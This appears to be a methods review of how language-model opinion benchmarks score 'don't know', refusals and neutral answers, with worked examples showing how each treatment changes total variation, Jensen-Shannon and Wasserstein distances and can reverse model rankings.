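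Removing the questions also makes the models look more willing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of refusals and invalid replies falls from 19.5% on the full set to 7.4% on the reduced one, and Claude Opus 4.7's falls from 20.8% to 11.8%. A study that removes questions should report the refusal rate on the full set.

The cutoff is also abrupt. A question that a model refuses all 20 times is dropped for everyone, but one that it refuses 19 times is kept, and the single usable answer counts as the model's opinion. To test how much chance mattered, the researchers redrew the 20 replies to each question, with replacement, 5,000 times. A question with one usable answer would drop out of (19/20)²⁰ = 36% of these draws. The number of remaining questions ranged from 41 to 45 and averaged 44.3.

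The models' overall scores changed noticeably in this test, and the researchers conclude that any one model's score doesn't mean much on its own. The differences between groups of people, such as those with more and less education, were stable. That supports their main findings, but only for the 45 questions that remained after the first cut, because the test didn't include the eight removed questions.

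The researchers made no adjustment for people's nonanswers in the main analysis. The average respondent gave valid answers to 45.4 of the 47 questions, so only about 3% of answers were missing.

### Dropping an answer or dropping the person

When someone leaves a question unanswered, the analyst can remove that person from that question only (*available-case* treatment) or from the whole study (*listwise deletion*, or complete-case analysis). Chapala and colleagues use available cases, citing Sun and colleagues as a precedent, so someone who answers nine of their ten questions still counts in those nine.

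Listwise deletion bases every question's result on the same people, but it discards many valid answers, and a nonanswer to one question can change the result of another. Suppose 100 people answer question A, and 48 of them support the policy it describes. Twenty of the 100, including 6 of the supporters, say "don't know" to question B. The available-case result for A is 48 / 100 = 48%. Listwise deletion removes those 20 people from A as well, which gives 42 / 80 = 52.5% and turns a minority into a majority.

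Dropping everyone who skipped any question shrinks the sample quickly as the number of questions grows. If 5% of people skip each of ten questions, and the skips are unrelated, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) answer all ten. The actual loss is usually smaller because nonanswers tend to come from the same people, but the people left are more likely to be well informed about politics. For a benchmark that compares one question at a time, the available-case treatment is usually better because it keeps everyone who answered the question being compared.

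Some analyses need complete answers because they study how a person's answers are related. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared simulated people with real ones across 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from ANES. They built simple statistical generators as a baseline for the language models. Two of these model how answers to different questions are related, and the researchers fitted both to people who had answered every question.

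On average, people left 1.1% of the World Values Survey questions and 6.0% of the ANES questions unanswered. If those gaps were spread at random, 33% of people (0.989¹⁰⁰) would have answered all 100 World Values Survey questions, but only 0.2% (0.94¹⁰⁰) would have answered all 100 ANES questions. The gaps weren't random, so more people than that answered every question, but in 147 of the 603 demographic groups that Kumagae and Kaneko took from ANES, fewer than 50 people did.

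For those groups, Kumagae and Kaneko filled each gap with the group's median answer and kept every respondent. This keeps the sample large, but it assigns an opinion to each person who gave none. It also makes little sense for questions with unordered options, as they acknowledge, because the median of a list of religions depends on how the survey arbitrarily numbered them.

### Skipping questions pair by pair

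For their main measure, Kumagae and Kaneko compare two respondents at a time and use only the questions that both of them answered. The Gower distance between respondents u and v is an average over those questions:

d(u, v) = Σ w(m) · d(m) / Σ w(m)

Here m indexes the questions, and w(m) is 1 if both respondents answered question m and 0 otherwise. On an ordered question, d(m) is the gap between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. On an unordered one, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.

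Suppose a real person and a simulated one answer 4 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and pick the same option on an unordered question. On a third question, the real person says "don't know" and the simulated one gives a different answer. The first gap is 3/9 = 0.33, the second is 0, and the third question is left out, so the distance is (0.33 + 0) / 2 = 0.17. If the third question were unordered and "don't know" counted as an ordinary answer, its gap would be 1 and the distance would be (0.33 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.44.

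Kumagae and Kaneko let models answer "can't decide" on rating-scale questions, using the code 99 or −1 depending on the survey, but not on multiple-choice questions. They treat this answer as missing, along with refusals and any other reply they can't match to an option. A simulated person therefore gets no credit for matching a real person when both answer "can't decide" to the same question.

Kumagae and Kaneko treat similar answers differently elsewhere in the same study. Nine agree–disagree questions in the World Values Survey offer "Hard to say", which they keep as a real answer. They treat the options in those questions as unordered because "Hard to say" has no position between agreeing and disagreeing. They also keep "don't know; haven't thought much about it" as a separate category when they describe people's political ideology in the personas. This retains the politically uninterested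 people whom an analyst would exclude by requiring a complete profile.

Skipping unanswered questions pair by pair can distort the score if one side has more missing answers than the other. Kumagae and Kaneko measure the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated person. They divide the 95th percentile of those distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the most similar other real person. A result of 1 means that the simulated people resemble the real ones as closely as another sample of real people would, and higher numbers mean a worse match.

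Real people leave more questions unanswered than simulated people do, so two real people have fewer questions that both answered, which makes a close match by chance more likely. Two people who answer yes or no at random agree on all of five questions one time in 32, but on all of three questions one time in eight. The distances between real people therefore come out too small, and dividing by them makes the models' results too high.

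To measure this effect, Kumagae and Kaneko matched each simulated person with a randomly chosen real person and deleted the simulated answers to every question the real person had left blank. The results improved by 0.03 to 0.05 on ANES and by at most 0.014 on the World Values Survey, where people had answered nearly every question.

All six models still did worse than a baseline that draws each answer separately from the real distribution, so the main conclusion held. But some margins shrank a lot. On ANES, Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.277 against the baseline's 1.250, a difference of 0.027. With the nonresponse gaps added, the scores were 1.237 and 1.222, a difference of 0.015. Unequal nonresponse accounted for nearly half of the model's apparent shortfall there.

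Pairs also need a minimum number of shared answers. Someone who answered only two questions has a distance of zero from everyone who gave the same two answers, and can be the closest match for a large part of the sample. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore required at least 10 valid answers out of 100, which removed 2 people from the World Values Survey and 22 from ANES.

### The rules side by side

| Study and data | Nonanswer option shown to the model | People's nonanswers | Model's nonanswers | Measure |
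|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues: OpinionQA | "Refused", usually last | Left out of the opinion score, with a separate refusal rate | Same as for people | 1-Wasserstein, converted to a score from 0 to 1 |
| Chapala and colleagues: ANES, World Values Survey | None | Removed from each question, the rest rescaled | No option to choose | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Moore and colleagues: Roper Center polls | None of the 17 removed labels | Removed, the rest rescaled | Left out of the measure based on answer letters, but can affect total entropy | Correlation between people's and models' uncertainty |
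| Durmus and colleagues: GlobalOpinionQA | "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" on some questions | Included if n(c) counts them | An ordinary answer | 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance |
| *People Are Not Just Their Countries*: European Social Survey | None, but the model replies freely | No adjustment | Question removed for all models if one model never answers it | Average gap on the answer scale |
| Kumagae and Kaneko: ANES, World Values Survey | A "cannot decide" code on rating scales only | Skipped in each pair | Skipped in each pair | Ratio of Gower distances to the closest match |

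Later studies often reuse the questions from one benchmark with the measure from another. For example, Meister and colleagues took 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and scored them with total variation. This measure doesn't place answers on a scale, so Santurkar and colleagues' reason for leaving out "Refused" no longer applies. Anyone who uses the OpinionQA questions without the Wasserstein distance has to decide again whether to score refusals.

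## How each treatment changes the distance score

The zoning question in the poll Morris used is a good test of these rules because 29% of people answered "don't know" and none of the simulated respondents did. It has only three answers, so readers can work out every score by hand.

| | Limit the rules | Keep the rules | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Model | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
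| People, "don't know" dropped | 0.394 | 0.606 | |
| Model, "don't know" dropped | 0.59 | 0.41 | |

### One question, scored each way

The total variation distances are:

- "don't know" kept: ½ (0.31 + 0.02 + 0.29) = 0.31
- "don't know" dropped: ½ (0.196 + 0.196) = 0.196

Dropping the "don't know" answers lowers the distance by more than a third. The 0.31 score with them included is less informative about opinions than it seems, because a model that never answers "don't know" can't score below 0.29 on this question. This model came close to that minimum even though it put the wrong side in the lead.

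Many different models would score exactly 0.29, including one that split 57% in favor of limiting the rules and 43% against, and one that split 28% in favor and 72% against. As long as the model gives each side at least as large a share as people did, total variation is the same however the extra 29 points are divided.

For the Jensen–Shannon measures, the average of the two distributions is 0.435, 0.42 and 0.145. With "don't know" kept, the two sums are:

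- people: 0.28 log₂(0.28/0.435) + 0.43 log₂(0.43/0.42) + 0.29 log₂(0.29/0.145) = 0.127
- model: 0.59 log₂(0.59/0.435) + 0.41 log₂(0.41/0.42) + 0 = 0.245

The divergence is the average of the two, 0.186, and the distance is √0.186 = 0.431. With "don't know" dropped, the same steps give a divergence of 0.028 and a distance of 0.167. The treatment matters more here than for total variation. Dropping "don't know" lowers the Jensen–Shannon distance by 61% and the divergence by 85%, compared with 37% for total variation.

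The Wasserstein distance needs a position for every answer. If "limit" is at 0 and "keep" is at 1, and the analyst drops "don't know", 0.196 of the probability has to travel the full length of the scale, so the distance is 0.196. If the analyst puts "don't know" at 0.5, which assumes that undecided people stand halfway between the two sides, the order becomes "limit", "don't know", "keep". The running totals are then 0.28 and 0.57 for people and 0.59 and 0.59 for the model, and each step is half the length of the scale:

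0.5 × (0.31 + 0.02) = 0.165

Keeping the "don't know" answers raises the other two measures but lowers this one. This measure places undecided respondents in the middle of the scale, only half a scale away from either end, so the model's lack of them adds fairly little to the score.

A program that numbers the answers in list order would put "don't know" one step beyond "keep", giving a distance of (0.31 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.30. If the questionnaire had listed "keep" before "limit", the same program would return (0.02 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.155. The score would nearly halve even though nobody's answer had changed. Santurkar and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving "Refused" off the scale.

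| Treatment of "don't know" | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as a separate answer | 0.310 | 0.431 | Needs a position |
| Dropped | 0.196 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| Placed at the midpoint | | | 0.165 |
| Numbered after "keep" | | | 0.300 |

Some conclusions hold under every reasonable treatment. On zoning, a guess that spreads its probability evenly over the answers has a total variation distance of 0.097 with "don't know" kept and 0.106 with it dropped, and a Wasserstein distance of 0.075 with "don't know" at the midpoint. All three distances are smaller than the model's, so the model did badly by any of these standards.

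### Splitting the divergence into two parts

An analyst can calculate exactly how much of the Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from unequal nonanswer rates and how much comes from different opinions.

The split can be understood as a guessing game. Someone flips a coin to choose between the people and the model, draws an answer from that source, and shows it to a player who has to guess where it came from. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the answer gives about its source. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. On the zoning question, a "don't know" identifies the source with certainty, because only people chose it.

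Now suppose the player learns about the answer in two stages. The player first hears only whether it was substantive and, if it was, then hears which side it took. The information from the two stages adds up to the total.

Let a be the people's nonanswer rate, b the model's, and r = (a + b)/2 their average. Let p(i) and q(i) be the people's and the model's shares on substantive answer i after renormalizing. The share of all people who gave answer i is then (1 − a) p(i), and the model's share is (1 − b) q(i). Pooling the substantive answers from both sources gives the mixture:

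m(i) = [(1 − a) p(i) + (1 − b) q(i)] / (2 − a − b)

In the divergence formula, each substantive answer contributes the logarithm of a ratio, and for people that logarithm separates into two terms:

log₂[P(i)/M(i)] = log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − r)] + log₂[p(i)/m(i)]

The first term is the same for every substantive answer and depends only on the nonanswer rates. The second depends only on which side the answer takes. The same is true for the model, with b and q in place of a and p. Collecting the terms gives:

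rate part = ½ {a log₂(a/r) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − r)]} + ½ {b log₂(b/r) + (1 − b) log₂[(1 − b)/(1 − r)]}

opinion part = ½ (1 − a) Σ p(i) log₂[p(i)/m(i)] + ½ (1 − b) Σ q(i) log₂[q(i)/m(i)]

As before, a term with a share of zero counts as zero. For zoning, a = 0.29, b = 0 and r = 0.145, and the mixture is 0.509 "limit" and 0.491 "keep":

- rate part: ½ (0.290 − 0.190) + ½ (0 + 0.226) = 0.163
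- opinion part: ½ × 0.71 × 0.0380 + ½ × 1 × 0.0192 = 0.023

The parts add up to the full divergence of 0.186. About 88% of it comes from "don't know" answers, which people gave and the model didn't. If the model had perfectly reproduced the split among people who took a side, its Jensen–Shannon distance would have fallen only from 0.431 to √0.163 = 0.404.

The opinion part (0.023) is slightly smaller than the divergence with "don't know" dropped (0.028), mainly because only 85.5% of the pooled answers are substantive. The split applies only to the divergence, because the square roots of the parts (0.404 and 0.152) don't add up to the distance (0.431). A study that reports distances should therefore convert them to divergences before splitting them.

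Keeping nonanswers can also make a model look closer to people. When people and the model have the same nonanswer rate a, the rate part is zero and the opinion part is (1 − a) times the divergence with nonanswers dropped. If half of the people's responses and half of the model's are "don't know", keeping them halves the divergence, even if the remaining responses disagree completely. Total variation shrinks in the same proportion.

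### The penalty for never saying "don't know"

If a model matches people's substantive answers exactly but never gives a nonanswer, its whole divergence is the rate part with b = 0:

JSD = ½ [a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) − (2 − a) log₂(1 − a/2)]

| People's "don't know" rate | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
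| 13% | 0.13 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 29% | 0.29 | 0.163 | 0.40 |

When the rate of "don't know" answers, a, is low, the divergence is close to a/2, so the distance is close to √(a/2), which rises steeply from zero. The first percentage point of "don't know" answers adds 0.07 to a perfect model's distance, more than half of what the first three points add together.

These penalties are large compared with those for actual disagreement. Suppose everyone answers a yes-or-no question, and people split 60% to 40% while the model splits 30% to 70%. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.258. It is slightly higher, 0.261, when 13% of people answer "don't know" and the model never does but matches the split among everyone else. When only 3% of people answer "don't know", the same omission adds about as much distance as a 14-point disagreement.

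The treatment of "don't know" greatly affects the Jensen–Shannon distance on Trump approval, even though few people gave that answer. Among people, 42% approve, 55% disapprove and 3% "don't know". The model's published shares are 39%, 60% and about 0%, which need rescaling because rounding makes them total 99%. After rescaling, dropping "don't know" lowers the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.13 to 0.03, while the total variation distance falls only from 0.056 to 0.039.

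That 0.13 also depends on rounding. If six of the 1,500 simulated respondents had said "don't know", their share of 0.4% would still round to zero, but the penalty from unequal rates alone would fall from 0.12 to 0.09. When computing Jensen–Shannon distances from published percentages, it is worth trying to get the original counts, at least for answers with very small shares.

### Comparing countries with different rates

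If people's "don't know" answers are in GlobalOpinionQA's data, the same penalty can lower the similarity scores (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance) that Durmus and colleagues use to compare countries. It can even make a model look closer to the country it disagrees with more. Take a model that answers yes 30% of the time, no 70% of the time and never "don't know", and two invented countries:

| | Yes | No | Don't know | Similarity to the model |
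|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country V | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.742 |
| Country W | 26.1% | 60.9% | 13% | 0.739 |

People in Country W who took a side split 30% to 70%, the same as the model. In Country V, the model is off by 30 points and has the wrong side in the lead, yet it scores as marginally closer to Country V when "don't know" is kept. Dropping "don't know" raises its similarity to Country W to 1 and leaves its similarity to Country V unchanged.

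The rates may also differ between countries only because some surveys were done by phone and others online. If a country's rate were 1% online and 13% by phone, a model that matched all of the country's substantive answers would have a similarity of 0.93 to the online sample and 0.74 to the phone sample.

Two countries with the same average rate of "don't know" answers can also receive different penalties. Suppose a survey has ten questions and the model matches every substantive answer. If 3% of people say "don't know" to each question, the average distance is 0.12. If 30% say it to one question and nobody says it to the other nine, the average is 0.04, because the distance rises more slowly at higher rates.

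If the countries had equal "don't know" rates on every question, counting those answers would mostly preserve the order of the countries but shrink the gaps between their distances. Suppose the model's distances from two countries are 0.10 and 0.20 with "don't know" dropped. If 13% of people in both countries say "don't know" and the model never does, counting those answers raises the distances to about 0.28 and 0.33. The gap falls from 0.10 to about 0.05, and a reader might conclude that the model represents both publics about equally badly.

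### Two models that change places

The choice of treatment can also decide which of two models scores closer to people. In an invented example for the zoning question, model C answers "don't know" about as often as people do, but overstates support for keeping the rules. Model D matches people's split between the sides almost exactly, but never answers "don't know".

| | Limit | Keep | Don't know |
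|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Model C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model D | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0 |

With "don't know" kept, the total variation distances are:

- Model C: ½ (0.08 + 0.07 + 0.01) = 0.08
- Model D: ½ (0.11 + 0.18 + 0.29) = 0.29

Model C wins easily. To drop "don't know", the analyst divides Model C's other shares by 0.70, which gives 0.286 and 0.714. The people's shares are 0.394 and 0.606, and Model D's don't change:

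- Model C: 0.394 − 0.286 = 0.109, before rounding the shares
- Model D: 0.394 − 0.390 = 0.004

Now Model D wins by an even larger factor. The Jensen–Shannon distance reverses in the same way:

| | Model C | Model D | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, kept | 0.08 | 0.29 | C |
| Total variation, dropped | 0.109 | 0.004 | D |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, kept | 0.08 | 0.40 | C |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, dropped | 0.098 | 0.004 | D |
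| Wasserstein, "don't know" at the midpoint | 0.075 | 0.145 | C |

Both orders are valid. Model D is better for learning how people with a view on zoning divide. Model C would be more useful to a housing campaign, because a campaign that relied on Model D would conclude that 61% of the public had already decided to keep the rules. The real figure was 43%, and nearly a third hadn't taken a side.

Splitting the divergence into a rate part and an opinion part shows where each model does well. Model C has a rate part of about 0.0001 and an opinion part of 0.007. Model D has a rate part of 0.163 and an opinion part of about 0.00001. Readers can then choose the model that suits their purpose, which a single distance wouldn't let them do.

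### When a model refuses almost every time

Dropping nonanswers works badly for a model that almost always gives them. Renormalizing multiplies each remaining share, and any error in it, by 1/(1 − b), where b is the model's nonanswer rate. That factor is 1.4 at a rate of 29%, 10 at 90% and 50 at 98%.

Suppose a model puts 0.980 on "Refused", 0.012 on A and 0.008 on B. After renormalizing, its opinion distribution is 60% A and 40% B. If a small change to the prompt moves 0.004 of the probability from A to B, the distribution becomes 40% A and 60% B. At this refusal rate, even a slight preference for whichever option is labelled A is enough to decide which answer gets the majority.

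Repeated sampling has the same weakness. Imagine a public that splits 50–50 and a model whose substantive answers also come out 50–50 in the long run, so that the true distance is zero. The analyst collects 200 replies, of which 196 are refusals and four take a side. The possible results are:

| Split of the four answers | Probability | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2 | 6/16 | 0 |
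| 3 to 1, either way | 8/16 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 0, either way | 2/16 | 0.50 |

The average distance is (8/16 × 0.25) + (2/16 × 0.50) = 0.19. This model's opinions match the public's, yet its average distance is about the same as the real model's distance on zoning with "don't know" dropped. If all 200 replies had taken a side, chance would have produced an average distance of about 0.03. Since chance nearly always adds to a distance, a model that often refuses will tend to look further from the public because it gave fewer answers.

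When a model always refuses a question, rescaling makes each share 0/0, which is undefined. Some programs stop with an error. Others return a missing value, which a later step may drop from the average without warning, so that the average covers fewer questions for this model than for others. Substituting an even split or a distance of 1 would score the model on opinions it never expressed.

Keeping refusals avoids the division by zero, but the distance then almost entirely measures refusal. If 2% of people refuse and the model always does, the total variation distance is 0.98, whatever people think about the subject.

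The opinion part of the divergence stays stable too, because it gives the model's substantive answers less weight as they become rarer. It is exactly zero for a model that always refuses, because there are no substantive answers to compare. A table should therefore mark it as missing rather than as a perfect match.

### A test on American election data

Unusually, Chapala and colleagues checked whether their treatment of nonanswers affected their results. They had dropped people's nonanswers to ten questions from the American National Election Studies. To test the effect, they put the nonanswers back as one extra category, gave the simulated respondents a share of zero in it, and recomputed the Jensen–Shannon divergence for 290 combinations of a question and a demographic group. They ranked the combinations from best to worst match under each treatment. The Spearman correlation between the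 two rankings was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Chapala and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend on leaving out nonresponse.

The check does show that the combinations with the best and worst matches stayed broadly the same. But a correlation of 0.90 leaves room for a fair amount of movement. For 290 items without ties, it corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of:

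√[(1 − 0.90) × (290² − 1) / 6] = 37 places

A rank correlation also can't detect a change in the distances themselves. With the original question wording, the average divergence over the ten questions was 0.090 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.142 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.180 for Llama-3.1-8B. Applying the penalty formula to the published nonresponse rates suggests that including nonresponse would raise GPT-4.1-mini's average to about 0.14, roughly the same as Llama-3.1-70B's average without nonresponse. A reader comparing two studies that treat nonresponse differently could therefore mistake the effect of the treatment for a difference between models.

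The order of the study's three models would probably stay the same, because none of them could abstain and all three would receive nearly the same penalty. For the same reason, the check can't show what would happen if one model said "don't know" as often as people and another never did, as was the case when Models C and D changed places.

The ranking was also likely to be stable because most questions had similar nonresponse rates. Nonresponse was between 12.8% and 13.7% on eight questions; the exceptions were gay marriage (1.3%) and the state of the economy (0.3%). For the sample as a whole, nonresponse adds between 0.067 and 0.072 to the divergence on those eight questions, and adding almost the same amount to most scores barely changes their order.

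Such similar rates on subjects as different as guns, refugees and opioid addiction are suspicious, since "don't know" rates usually vary a lot with the subject. The explanation is in the ANES (2022) codebook. ANES interviewed people before the 2020 election and tried to interview them again afterwards. All eight questions with nonresponse near 13% come from the second interview, and the other two come from the first. Each of the eight has separate codes for "Refused", "Don't know", an interview that broke off, and "No post-election interview". All of these codes are negative, so a program that removes every negative code treats people who were never asked a question as if they had declined to answer it.

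The number of missed interviews is public. According to ANES's *2020 Time Series Study*, the new sample recruited for that year had 5,441 people in the first interview, the same number that Chapala and colleagues used, and 4,779 in the second. (The codebook's table gives 4,783, apparently because it still includes four interviews that the organization deleted after finding that the wrong person had answered.) The difference between the two interviews is:

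(5,441 − 4,779) / 5,441 = 662 / 5,441 = 12.2%

Missed interviews therefore account for nearly all of the nonresponse on the eight questions. The rest is 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, or 0.7% to 1.7% of the people who took part in the second interview. It includes interviews that broke off, so the share who answered "don't know" or refused may be even lower.

Missing the second interview is very weak evidence of someone's views on guns or health insurance. The second interview took a median of 78 minutes, as DeBell, Amsbary and colleagues (2022) report in *Methodology Report for the ANES 2020 Time Series Study*, and these people had already completed a long one before the election. They may still differ from those who came back, but survey weights should handle that difference. A model can't reproduce a missed interview by answering "don't know" more often.

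Missed interviews also affect who is in the ranked groups. Two of the traits that Chapala and colleagues used, interest in politics and discussing politics with family and friends, come from the second interview. People who missed that interview have no recorded answer for either trait, so groups based on these traits exclude them. If the check included any such groups, they would have had much lower nonresponse on the eight questions, and a much smaller penalty, than groups based on party or race. This difference may explain some of the movement in the ranking.

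If the analyst first removes everyone who missed the second interview from the eight questions, about 1.3% of the remaining answers are missing on average. Including those missing answers would raise GPT-4.1-mini's average divergence from 0.090 to about 0.095, instead of to 0.14. Dropping nonanswers was therefore reasonable for these ten questions, because very few of the people asked failed to answer. This doesn't apply to a question like the one on zoning, where 29% of the people asked chose "don't know".

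## Where neutral options belong on the scale

A neutral answer such as "neither good nor bad" is a position, so it stays in the opinion distribution when an analyst drops "don't know", though some people who choose it have no opinion. If a measure uses the order of the answers, the analyst also has to decide where the neutral answer goes in that order. Many questionnaires list it last, after the two sides it lies between, so the order of the list doesn't show where it belongs on the scale.

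### What a middle answer can mean

Suppose a pollster asks whether it is good or bad for society that fewer Americans belong to a religion, and three people answer "neither". The first thinks the benefits and harms cancel out. The second thinks religious membership makes no difference to society. The third has never considered the matter and picks "neither" to avoid taking a side. The first two have opinions, but the third would probably have chosen "don't know" if the pollster had offered it.

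*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites a study from 2000 in which people used the middle category both to express moderate agreement and to show that they were undecided. It also cites Johns (2005), who found that a middle option makes answers more valid on subjects where many people are truly neutral and less valid on polarizing ones. A middle option therefore doesn't replace the option to decline to answer.

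On three questions from the experiments with "don't know" options, the share of middle answers fell by a quarter to a third when people had a way to give no opinion. In Pew's Australian ratings, it fell by 14 percentage points from 47% for Chinese universities (a 30% drop) and by 13 points from 40% for Chinese entertainment (33%). On van de Maat's Dutch question about income differences, the drop was 25% to 33%, depending on the formats compared.

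In Pew's July 2021 survey, 61% of Americans called the declining white share of the population "neither good nor bad" on a question with no "don't know" option. If the same fraction of those answers were really nonanswers as among the Australians, 15 to 20% of the public gave a nonanswer. That is only a guess, since Americans may have firmer views on this subject than Australians have on Chinese universities.

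### OpinionQA's rule

Santurkar and colleagues number the options in the order the survey lists them. On a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the middle option gets a 3, which correctly places it midway between the two ends. But if a question lists "very good", "very bad" and then "neither good nor bad", the same method numbers them 1, 2 and 3, which places "neither" further from "very good" than "very bad" is.

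To prevent this, they give the last option before "Refused" the mean of the other options' numbers when it is what they call hedging, such as "neither" or "about the same". For example, if "very good" is 1 and "very bad" is 2, "neither good nor bad" is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

The rule applies to at least 54% of the 158 OpinionQA questions on gender that Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) selected for *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. In the released data, the neutral option has the value 1.5 in 84 of these questions and 2.5 in another two. The rule also suits some questions on other subjects, such as whether technology companies have too much power, not enough, or about the right amount. The last of these answers clearly belongs between the other two.

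Here is an invented example with two models:

| | Very good (1) | Neither (1.5) | Very bad (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model E | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Model F | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |

Model E nearly always gives the neutral answer. Model F never does, and it puts the wrong side in the lead. Because the positions are now half a step apart, each difference in the running totals has to be multiplied by the distance to the next position. *ChronoCulture* (2026) writes the Wasserstein distance in this more general form, where the positions a(1), a(2) and so on run from lowest to highest:

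W(P, Q) = Σ |P(≤a(j)) − Q(≤a(j))| · [a(j+1) − a(j)]

The running totals are 0.30 and 0.60 for people, 0.10 and 0.90 for Model E, and 0.70 and 0.70 for Model F:

- Model E: 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.25
- Model F: 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.25

The two models tie, although one hedges far too much and the other not at all.

Taking the mean works only when the remaining options are balanced around the middle. GlobalOpinionQA's question about sex between unmarried adults lists "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". Under OpinionQA's rule, the first three would be 1, 2 and 3, and "depends on the situation" would be their mean, 2, the same value as "morally unacceptable". Durmus and colleagues avoid the problem because their measure ignores the order of the options.

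The rule also makes the distance between two answers depend on where the survey lists the neutral option. If a question has five answers from "very good" to "very bad" and lists "neither" in the middle, the positions are 1 to 5, and moving from "somewhat good" to "somewhat bad" covers 2 / 4 = 50% of the scale. If the survey lists "neither" last, the other four answers are at 1 to 4 and "neither" is at 2.5, so the same move covers 1 / 3 = 33%.

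### A score that can't reach zero

OpinionQA's score is 1 − W/(N − 1), with "Refused" left out of N. With "very good", "very bad" and "neither", N is 3, so the published formula divides by 2. But the positions run only from 1 to 2, so the largest possible distance is 1. If every person answers "very good" and the model always answers "very bad", the score is:

1 − 1/2 = 0.5

Complete disagreement therefore scores 0.5. Models E and F each score 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, whereas dividing by the true maximum would give 0.75.

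More generally, if one of the N options is a neutral one at the end, the other N − 1 options have the numbers 1 to N − 1. The largest distance is then N − 2, and the lowest possible score is:

1 − (N − 2)/(N − 1) = 1/(N − 1)

This minimum score is 0.5 for three options and 0.25 for five. Across the 158 gender questions, a model that disagreed as much as possible with a unanimous public on every question would have an average score of at least (84 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) / 158 = 0.27.

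The preprint and the conference version of the OpinionQA paper give the same formula and describe N − 1 as the largest possible distance. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) repeats that description. The published OpinionQA scores have this floor only if the released code divides by N − 1 on these questions too, so comparing new results with them requires checking the code first.

If it does, the floor affects comparisons between models, because errors on questions with a neutral option at the end lower a model's score half as much as errors on ordinary questions, or a little more. Suppose a test has one ordinary four-point question and one "very good / very bad / neither" question. A model that is completely wrong on the first and perfect on the second averages (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, while a model that is perfect on the first and completely wrong on the second averages (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

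The remedy is to divide by the distance between the highest and lowest positions, as Merzlyakova and colleagues and *ChronoCulture* do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly divides by the greatest distance between any two responses. The choice of divisor matters for anyone who reuses OpinionQA's numbers for the answers, as *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (2025) does, because those numbers include the half-step positions.

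### When "not sure" ends up in the middle

Pew's Halloween costume question has four ordered answers, followed by "not sure" and "refused". OpinionQA's score leaves out "refused", so "not sure" becomes the last option. If "not sure" counts as hedging, its position is the mean of the four ordered answers, (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5, halfway between "sometimes acceptable" and "rarely acceptable". Otherwise, its position is 5, one step beyond "never acceptable".

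The published rule doesn't settle which of these applies. Its two examples of hedging, "neither" and "about the same", are positions, unlike "not sure". The released data contain a number for each substantive option, so users can look up how this question is coded.

Neither number is right, and they can favor different models. Suppose 20% of people answer "not sure", and two models match everyone else but never give that answer. Model G divides the 20% equally between "sometimes" and "rarely", and Model H puts it all on "never":

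| Position of "not sure" | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, on a scale from 1 to 4 | (0.20 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.033 | (0.20 × 1.5) / 3 = 0.10 |
| 5, on a scale from 1 to 5 | (0.10 × 3 + 0.10 × 2) / 4 = 0.125 | (0.20 × 1) / 4 = 0.05 |

Both models replaced "not sure" answers with opinions that nobody expressed. Model G's substitutes were moderate and Model H's were extreme, so Model G's penalty is a third of Model H's when "not sure" sits in the middle of the scale, but Model H does better when it sits at the end.

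Putting "not sure" in the middle of the scale also favors a model that claims ignorance. If the public divides evenly among the four ordered answers, a model that always answers "not sure" has a distance of 0.25 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 1.0 before rescaling, the lowest possible for a model that always gives the same answer. A model that always answers "never" has a distance of 1.5.

The simplest solution is to treat "not sure" like any other nonanswer and keep it off the scale. For example, a question from a Stack Overflow survey codes its ordered answers from 1 to 5 and "Unsure" as 6. *MetaPersona* (2026) removes the sixes before computing any measure that uses the order of the answers.

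### How often models choose neutral answers

Without a persona, a model may hedge on subjects where many people take a side. On a GlobalOpinionQA question about sex between unmarried adults, one model gave 67.3% of its probability to "depends on the situation" and only 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", the answer of about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which left at most 25.6% for "depends on the situation". Naming a country removed most of the hedging, but the model overstated Russian disapproval by more than 40 points.

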